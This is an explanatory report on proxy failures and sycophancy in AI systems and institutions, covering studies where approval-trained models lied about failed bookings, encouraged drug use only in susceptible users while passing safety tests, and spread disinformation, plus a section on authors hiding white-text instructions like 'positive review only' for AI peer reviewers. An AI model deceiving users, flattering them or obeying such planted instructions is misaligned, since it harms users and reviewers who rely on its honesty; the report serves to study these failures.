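Before the launch, the model had done well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI decided to launch the model because users had responded well.

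The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained partly to win approval was likely to pass. The testers' unease didn't depend on user approval, but it was vague, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the numbers.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice users come to regret, but not with harm they never connect to the chatbot.

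In its fuller account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The second result is more informative because it comes from ordinary use, but both depend on what the company's graders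 count as sycophantic.

In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Newgas recalls that many users complained and called for the old model to be brought back, though tighter usage limits and weaker models at launch also annoyed people. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI reports that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted in sensitive conversations.

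### Models that single out susceptible users

Several things changed at once in the GPT-4o case, but an experiment can isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ratings and repeated the process until ratings stopped improving.

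The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, the user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. In the second, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings to encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. In the third, it learned to agree with extreme political views, and in the fourth, it learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure about trying something harmful. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

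Not all users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style conversations with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from background information about their character. It encouraged them to take drugs and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on approval favours giving harmful encouragement only to the users who rate it highly, because this earns the most good ratings. Suppose 98% of users give sound advice a good rating 90% of the time and harmful encouragement a good rating 30% of the time, while the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns good ratings 88.8% of the time, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns them 31.2% of the time. Giving harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else earns them 90% of the time. A company that looked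 at average ratings would see an improvement of 1.2 percentage points over sound advice for everyone, but not which users had produced it.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

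The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in conventional safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material, did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but led it to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

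Nobody has run this experiment on real users, and it would be hard to justify doing so. The simulated users' vulnerability was easier to detect than a real person's might be, although the result held when the background text didn't describe them as gullible. The experiment shows that training can exploit a weakness even when it is rare, but it doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots do this. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

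### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Businesses and campaigns may train models on the approval of customers or voters instead of the person typing. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, statements for real congressional candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities compared two messages and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

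GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives results for the second version on new items. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
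| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. These errors appeared despite instructions to be truthful.

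The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look starker than this. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table, and leaves out Llama's decrease. It also pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen. Most of the absolute increases are around one point or less, but they all came from a single round of training.

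Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive. It doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people, and Qwen's pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales. The paper's title refers to an essay about competitors who all sacrifice something they value to keep up with each other, but the pressure in the experiment came from an audience choosing between drafts, not from rivals adapting to one another.

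### Advice that takes the user's side

Because the audiences were simulated, those results don't show how agreement affects real people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

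Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The imagined conflicts produced larger effects.

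People still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair". Users can't easily tell when a chatbot's account of their own conduct is biased, so their ratings won't reflect the bias.

These experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones rather than neutral ones, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. They can't show how much of the difference came from support making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the live conversations, the chatbot was given only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single session, not whether they later apologised.

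Users react to chatbot flattery in different ways. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines discussions from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found constant praise irritating. Some tested the chatbot by proposing a bad business idea, pretending to be someone else or putting the same question to a rival product. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirming answers and said these answers helped them. People who post about flattery have probably noticed it, so the discussions provide little evidence about users who haven't.

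### Do human ratings teach flattery?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, tested the natural explanation that raters reward agreement and models learn to supply it. The researchers examined three collections of human ratings. A language model judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table's last two columns show the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

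| Dataset | Who gave the ratings | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap in points | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

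In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also occurred where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was more than 14 points in the first two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple claim that human ratings train models to flatter.

The evidence against that story is stronger for paid raters than for users. Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like thumbs-up ratings, because its raters asked their own questions, and its gap was far larger when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. A small gap in ratings could still produce a large change in a model. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the earlier example. Whether training would amplify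 this preference depends on whether the reward model learns to favour all agreement or only agreement with valid claims. The paper examines the ratings but doesn't train a model on them, so it doesn't test this.

Its second experiment did involve training. Developers often replace human raters with a language model that grades answers using a written rubric. The researchers chose 20 apparently good values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. They had a language model write the rubrics, without mentioning sycophancy in the instructions. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

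They trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and again with a rubric that emphasised the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite rubrics. The difference of 2.95 points was modest but appeared for all 20 values, and it had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. This result doesn't apply to rubrics in general, because rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

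The third experiment required no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person who had supposedly written them. Chatbots with a memory feature may receive similar profiles. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The matching profile made all 14 models more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the question.

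These profiles and messages were synthetic, so the 7 points aren't an estimate of how often real chatbots agree inappropriately. The result does fit OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. It also suggests that better raters alone won't solve the problem, because a model can adjust its answer to a particular user after training.

### Warmth, agreement and good evidence

Developers who train against sycophancy need a measure of it, and that measure can become a flawed proxy too. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five common ways to measure sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" or telling it about the user's background. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Different methods may also measure different things, since changing an answer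 under pressure isn't the same as praising too much.

Some tests may wrongly count good manners as sycophancy. A friend might say, "I can see why you were exhausted, but you should have told her you weren't coming." The friend acknowledges the person's point of view and still tells them they were wrong. Psychologists call this style conversational receptiveness, and it can make disagreements more productive.

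*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) examined four common signs of "social" sycophancy: validation, indirect language, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing. Among replies that told a Reddit poster they were in the wrong, those with more of these signs were also more receptive (correlation 0.64). The researchers then had a language model rewrite people's replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

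In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions. The improvement was only 0.13 points for model-written replies, which were already fairly receptive.

To separate judgement from manner, Isley and colleagues presented each conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means the model was no more lenient when the user was involved. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. These results are encouraging, but a model that excused everyone equally would also score 0.5.

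The criticism applies less directly to Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which varied whether the reply endorsed the user's action. They also varied how warm the reply sounded, but this made no significant difference to how people judged themselves. Their figure of 51% is more open to question because it treats Reddit's verdict as the standard. When Reddit's top comment and the model's verdict both went against the poster, participants in Isley and colleagues' experiment still thought the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time.

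Manner and judgement can still affect each other. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means it began to favour the user. When the model wrote its answer first and then revised only the style, the score was 0.48.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist users who are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models on factual and mathematical questions. When a model's first answer was correct, the user disputed it without evidence. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

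Before extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up an average of 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. Training it to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions reduced the rate at which it gave up correct answers by 32.9 points, but also reduced the rate at which it corrected wrong ones by 53.7 points. The drop in corrections was almost as large when the user presented the evidence as their own claim.

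In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this training made the model give in to pressure less. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at using at least one form of evidence. A test that measured only resistance to pressure would have counted all 12 as successes. Ma and colleagues found that resisting pressure and using evidence rely on many of the same internal components, which may explain why training one affects the other. Training on both kinds of example together worked better, but in 7 of the 16 cases it still failed to improve both behaviours.

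## How do failures arise among several organisations and models?

Training a chatbot to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence, because the training rewarded only the first skill. Employers can cause a similar problem when they pay people for only one part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an economic model of how this happens.

### Paying for one task and not another

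In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides their effort among several tasks. The employer measures some tasks with error and others not at all, and can base pay only on what it measures. Earlier theorists saw a bonus as a way to get more effort, but one that made the employee's income depend partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that a bonus shifts the employee's attention from one task to another. For example, critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

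Suppose a teacher spends five hours a week on tested skills and five on untested ones, and each hour on tested skills raises scores by one point. For every extra dollar of bonus per point, the teacher spends one more hour on tested skills, taking half of it from untested skills and half from free time. Pupils need both kinds of teaching, so the value of a week to them is the hours spent on tested skills multiplied by the hours spent on untested ones.

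| Bonus per point | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $2 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| $4 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| $6 | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| $8 | 13 | 1 | 13 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works longer and gives up little other teaching. With a $6 bonus, pupils are worse off than with none, although their gain in test scores has more than doubled. A school that looked only at scores would keep raising the bonus.

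In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own, starker version, the teacher's burden depends only on total effort, so the teacher has no reason to prefer either task until one pays more. Any bonus for scores then draws all the effort to the tested skills. If pupils gain nothing without the untested skills, the school does best to pay a fixed wage, provided teachers will do some work without a bonus. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it get harder to measure.

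An employer can sometimes avoid the conflict by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one person should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest. But this works only if the tasks can be separated and the employer knows what it is failing to measure. When several organisations affect the same outcome, there may be no single employer to design the jobs.

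### When each party meets its own target

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart failures to parties that affect one another. Each party has a simplified model of the world that often omits the others or represents them as random noise. Manheim distinguishes five types of failure that can result.

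In accidental steering, several parties together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect. Suppose four regions each catch 20 tonnes of fish from a shared stock, which collapses if the total catch exceeds 100 tonnes. Each region sees plenty of fish in its own waters and raises its catch to 30 tonnes. Any one region could do this safely if the others did not, but together the four take 120 tonnes and the stock collapses.

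Simple software can also cause these failures. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that set their prices based on each other's and raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 27% more than the first, the price rises by about a quarter each round. A $50 book would cost more than $10 million after 54 rounds.

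Coordination failure occurs when parties with compatible goals hinder each other. If ten equally good laboratories each spend a month applying for a share of a research fund, each gets a tenth of the money. If each spends three months applying, each still gets a tenth but does two months less research.

Adversarial misalignment requires someone to exploit a weakness in another party's model. Some electricity markets set prices with a known formula, so a power plant owner can time maintenance to push prices up, as Enron did. In input spoofing and filtering, the exploiter supplies false evidence or hides true evidence. A restaurant might post fake reviews or discourage dissatisfied customers from writing real ones.

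The last type, goal co-option, happens when someone controls a system that another party relies on, and changes its reward, training labels or output. For example, a contractor who labels messages for a spam filter could mark a client's adverts as harmless, and the filter would learn to let them through.

Manheim's paper shows how these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do, and many of its real cases come from finance and other human institutions. It also explains why testing one system at a time isn't enough. For example, both pricing programs on Amazon followed their rules correctly, and the failure came from their interaction.

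### Changes outside a system's view

Gilbert and colleagues start from the design of a single system and distinguish three kinds of feedback. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets cold uses control feedback. If it also learns from experience how early to turn on the heating, it uses behavioural feedback. Exo-feedback occurs when the system's use changes its wider surroundings. If thousands of homes install learning thermostats, they may shift the times at which a whole town draws electricity, or change the temperature people consider comfortable. No single thermostat detects these changes, but they affect the conditions in which all the thermostats operate. Content producers who adapt to a recommender are another source of exo-feedback.

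Gilbert and colleagues connect four design choices with the risk that each brings.

| Design choice | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow: information moves between people or organisations in ways that break existing norms | A recommender plans further ahead by tracking what keeps both viewers and video producers on a platform |
| What counts as reward | Reward hacking: the system earns reward in a way nobody wanted | A robot told to get close to a goal goes around a maze instead of through it |
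| Which information and actions to leave out | Regulatory capture: public bodies adapt their rules to the system | A road authority redesigns streets to suit one company's car sensors |
| Whether several learning agents share an environment | Goodhart's law: agents adapt to one another's behaviour | Trading algorithms reacted to each other in the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars in market value |

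These pairings are a rough guide, because one choice can bring several risks. A self-driving car that plans too far ahead may annoy other drivers by driving very slowly to save fuel, which is also a fault in its reward. The flash crash is also an imperfect example, because it involved competing algorithms, while the design choice concerns agents that a designer trains together. Such agents may learn to anticipate each other, but Gilbert and colleagues warn that they could also adapt faster than regulators can intervene. The researchers want designers to record all four choices in documents called Reward Reports.

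### One mechanism or many?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose a single mechanism for failures in brains, economies and ecosystems in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects its members by an imperfect proxy, it creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. Selection can produce this pressure even if nobody intends to cheat. For example, if universities hire researchers by the number of papers they publish, laboratories that cut corners will publish more and train more of the next generation.

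*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) models a competition in which those who score badly on a proxy risk elimination and newcomers copy the winners' practices. The model represents the proxy and the goal as two directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how much a practice aimed purely at the proxy contributes to the goal. At 60 degrees, such a practice contributes half as much as one aimed purely at the goal, and at 120 degrees it does harm.

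In Braganza's model, corruption settles at a level that depends on how much the proxy reveals about the goal and how much people care about doing their job well. Effort is highest when competition is moderate. The model doesn't predict total collapse, despite the word "inevitable" in the paper's title, and John and colleagues also describe proxy failure as often only partial.

This caution makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a tendency that may be weak or partial is compatible with almost any single case, including one in which the proxy keeps working. There are also theoretical exceptions, such as the insurer that loses no information by rewarding activity when everyone's costs are the same. Regressional failures can occur without any pressure on the people or things being measured. The general account gives a reason to look for failure wherever a proxy determines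 rewards, but how severe the failure is depends on the details of each case.

### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, and many reviewers now use language models to do it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Detection software had classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Authors want acceptances, reviewers want to finish on time, and organisers need enough reviews for every paper, and all of them can get this without anyone reading the papers carefully.

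Some authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported such instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counts 18 such papers and describes tricks such as white text, which a language model can read but a person won't notice. In Manheim's terms, this combines input spoofing with goal co-option, because the AI reviewer gets instructions as well as evidence from the paper.

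According to Lin, one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden instructions as a test of whether reviewers were following the rules. That defence is weak when the instruction asks for praise, because the author gains if the reviewer fails the test. In a 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), ICML, another large AI conference, compared such instructions to offering a bribe but accepted hidden text meant to detect AI use.

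The next year, ICML's organisers themselves hid such text in every paper. It told language models to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in their reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). Among reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, 506 submitted 795 reviews that the organisers traced to this instruction. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers.

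The method mostly catches people who give a chatbot the whole paper and paste in its answer, so it can't measure how many others broke the rule. The organisers also don't judge the quality of the reviews they caught. They measured compliance, which is a proxy for careful reviewing, but a reviewer can comply and still write a poor review.

Hidden tests can also mislead honest reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a similar scheme at the NeurIPS conference. The computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper after finding hidden text in it, believing its authors had added the text. Auer reversed the decision after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online.

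Authors can influence AI reviewers without hiding anything, through editing that conference rules generally allow. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 papers and their AI reviews, and had it rewrite each paper without human supervision. AI reviewers scored the new versions an average of 0.45 points higher. Clearer writing deserves a somewhat higher score, but the rewritten papers contained no new research.

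AI reviewers' scores also resemble each other. In the same study, they had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. A trick that fools one AI reviewer is therefore more likely to fool the others. Suppose a rewritten paper has a 20% chance of fooling each of three reviewers and must fool at least two to be accepted. It succeeds about 10% of the time if the reviewers make independent mistakes, but 20% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

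Human scores predicted ICLR's final decisions better than AI scores did. When the conference accepted one paper and rejected another, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Acceptance is only a proxy for quality, and the people who made the decisions had read the human reviews, so this doesn't prove that people recognise good science better.

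In theory, manipulating AI reviewers can improve peer review. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) models a journal whose reviewers can get AI reviews with little effort. If these reviews are poor and everyone relies on them, they no longer separate good papers from bad, and the review system collapses. If authors can hide instructions to the AI in their papers and the journal has a moderate chance of detecting them, only authors with weak papers take the risk. A hidden instruction then becomes evidence of a weak paper, which gives reviewers a reason to read some papers themselves.

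Once AI reviews are reasonably good, the benefit disappears and strict detection is best. Even with poor AI reviews, the argument depends on researchers with good papers staying honest and on the journal catching some of the others. The argument doesn't apply to open rewriting, which leaves nothing suspicious to find. The model shows that manipulation could help under particular conditions, but it isn't evidence that the hidden instructions of 2025 improved anyone's reviewing.

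### Output targets for programmers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

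AI may not have caused all of this increase. He et al. compared developers who had adopted AI with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had increased a developer's output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all the developers at once, so the comparison can't show how much of it came from AI.

Several checks suggest that developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces, though a target like this gives them a reason to. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but rose when each developer began using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. Pull request size is weaker evidence than it appears, because AI makes long code easy to write, but together the checks are good evidence against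 the simplest kinds of gaming.

The target did not count reviewing, and people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also suggest that a growing volume of code leads developers to use AI for reviewing. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, we would expect people to give less attention to an unrewarded task, but the amount of new code may explain much of the change here.

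The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it, and reviewers were looking less closely. Reversals also don't measure service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain in five years. He and colleagues therefore show that developers can double a measure of output without obvious gaming, but they don't show that customers got twice as much useful software.

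Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of production. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised commits, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished versions rose by only 30%.

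Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people. Suppose a team used to write and test ten changes a week. With AI, it can write 28 but test only 13, so it releases 30% more while untested changes pile up. A manager who counted changes written would report a 180% increase.

The developers in this study chose their tools and generally weren't working to a common target, so the small rise in releases isn't evidence of gaming. Releases are also still a proxy. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. Their dataset also leaves out much of the software that businesses buy or build for themselves, so the data can't show whether customers of the company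 with the doubling target were better off.

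## What can a designer find by analysis before launch?

The software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests could have listed beforehand what that number doesn't measure, especially careful reviewing. Designers of a machine-learning system can do a similar analysis before it has any users, using existing records, diagrams and structured lists of what might go wrong.

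A designer can find plenty of problems before launch in the imaginary coaching app, which is rewarded for estimated calories burned while the user's heart rate is between 100 and 140 beats a minute.

### Does the calorie total measure health?

The designers can begin with construct validity, which here means how well the calorie total measures health. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many unfair outcomes of computer systems come from confusing the measure with the concept. Inferring health or teaching ability from what can be observed always requires assumptions. The coaching app assumes at least that the device's estimate matches the energy a user spends and that spending more energy makes the user healthier.

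A measure should also be reliable, giving similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model based on pupils' test scores. The app's designers can check reliability by repeating the same walk on several days and comparing the totals.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Each gives the designers a question to ask about the calorie total.

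| Aspect | Question | Coaching app |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since runners score higher than people who sit all day |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | No, it omits sleep, strength and diet, and counts some arm movements as exercise |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | Compare totals with fitness tests |
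| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | Yes, including body weight, heat and caffeine |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that designers didn't build into it? | Check whether users with higher totals have lower blood pressure |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Check whether it rises when older users take up strength training |
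| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Users may eat more, cheat or overtrain |

A more accurate energy estimate wouldn't solve the problem. Under Keytel and colleagues' formula, a man who gains 20 kg is credited with about 29 more calories for each half-hour of exercise at the same pulse. The increase may be accurate, because a heavier body needs more energy to move, but an app that treats it as better health rewards him for gaining weight.

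The designers also need to know which users the device is less accurate for. In *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) had 58 Hispanic adults cycle for ten minutes while wearing watches from four brands and a breath analyser. The average overestimate was 22 calories for Apple, 57 for Samsung and 69 for Garmin. Fitbit's average was nearly right, but only after the researchers removed seven wildly high readings. Errors grew with body fat on all four brands. Skin tone made no clear difference, although only four participants had the darkest of the three skin types in the study.

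One short session with mostly young adults suggests that an app marketed for weight loss would have its worst data on the people it is most meant to help. A session like this can't establish how the watches perform in daily life. In *Developing and comparing a new BMI inclusive energy expenditure algorithm*, Wei, Romano and colleagues (2025) built a new formula because existing estimates had known errors in people with obesity.

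The heart-rate range has a similar flaw. Kostrna and colleagues estimated maximum heart rate as 208 minus 0.7 times age. By that formula, 140 beats a minute is 73% of the maximum for a 25-year-old, which they class as moderate exercise, and 88% for a 70-year-old, which they class as vigorous. A single upper limit therefore allows older users to work much harder relative to their capacity.

Evidence that the total tracks health has to cover both assumptions. For energy, the review *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* names two accurate methods: breath analysis and doubly labelled water, in which researchers track how quickly the body loses harmless marked atoms from a drink. For health, the designers would need records showing that people whose totals rose also became fitter or had lower blood pressure. Even those records could mislead them, because the change that raised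 the total may not be what improved health. Only an experiment can show whether it was, as in the ivabradine trial, where a lower pulse brought no detectable protection from heart attacks.

Evidence gathered before launch also comes from people who have no reason to raise the measured value. A ruler measures height well, but Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating sites where both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. A laboratory validation study wouldn't have predicted this. *The argument-based approach to validity* reports that studies of health measures usually lack evidence about the consequences of using them, which is the evidence a coaching app most needs.

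### What can each participant change?

To predict those consequences, the designers can list every participant who has a goal, the changes that person could make, and how much money or effort each change would take. This is an informal version of the best-response calculation in strategic classification.

| Participant | Aim | Possible change | Cost to them | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
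| User on a diet | Lose weight | Eats the calories the app reports | None at the time | Total stays high, weight loss stops |
| User with an insurance discount | Pay less | Shakes the wrist device | A few dull minutes | Total rises, health doesn't |
| Keen user | Beat yesterday's total | Trains longer every day | Tiredness, perhaps injury later | Total rises until the injury |
| Annoyed user | Fewer interruptions | Takes the device off | Almost none | Disappears from the average |
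| Staff | Report growth | Widen the heart-rate range | An hour's work | Total and physical strain both rise |
| Prompt writers | Write successful messages | Aim messages at times when people already move | None | Messages look effective |
| Device maker | Fewer complaints | Raises all estimates | A software update | Every total rises |

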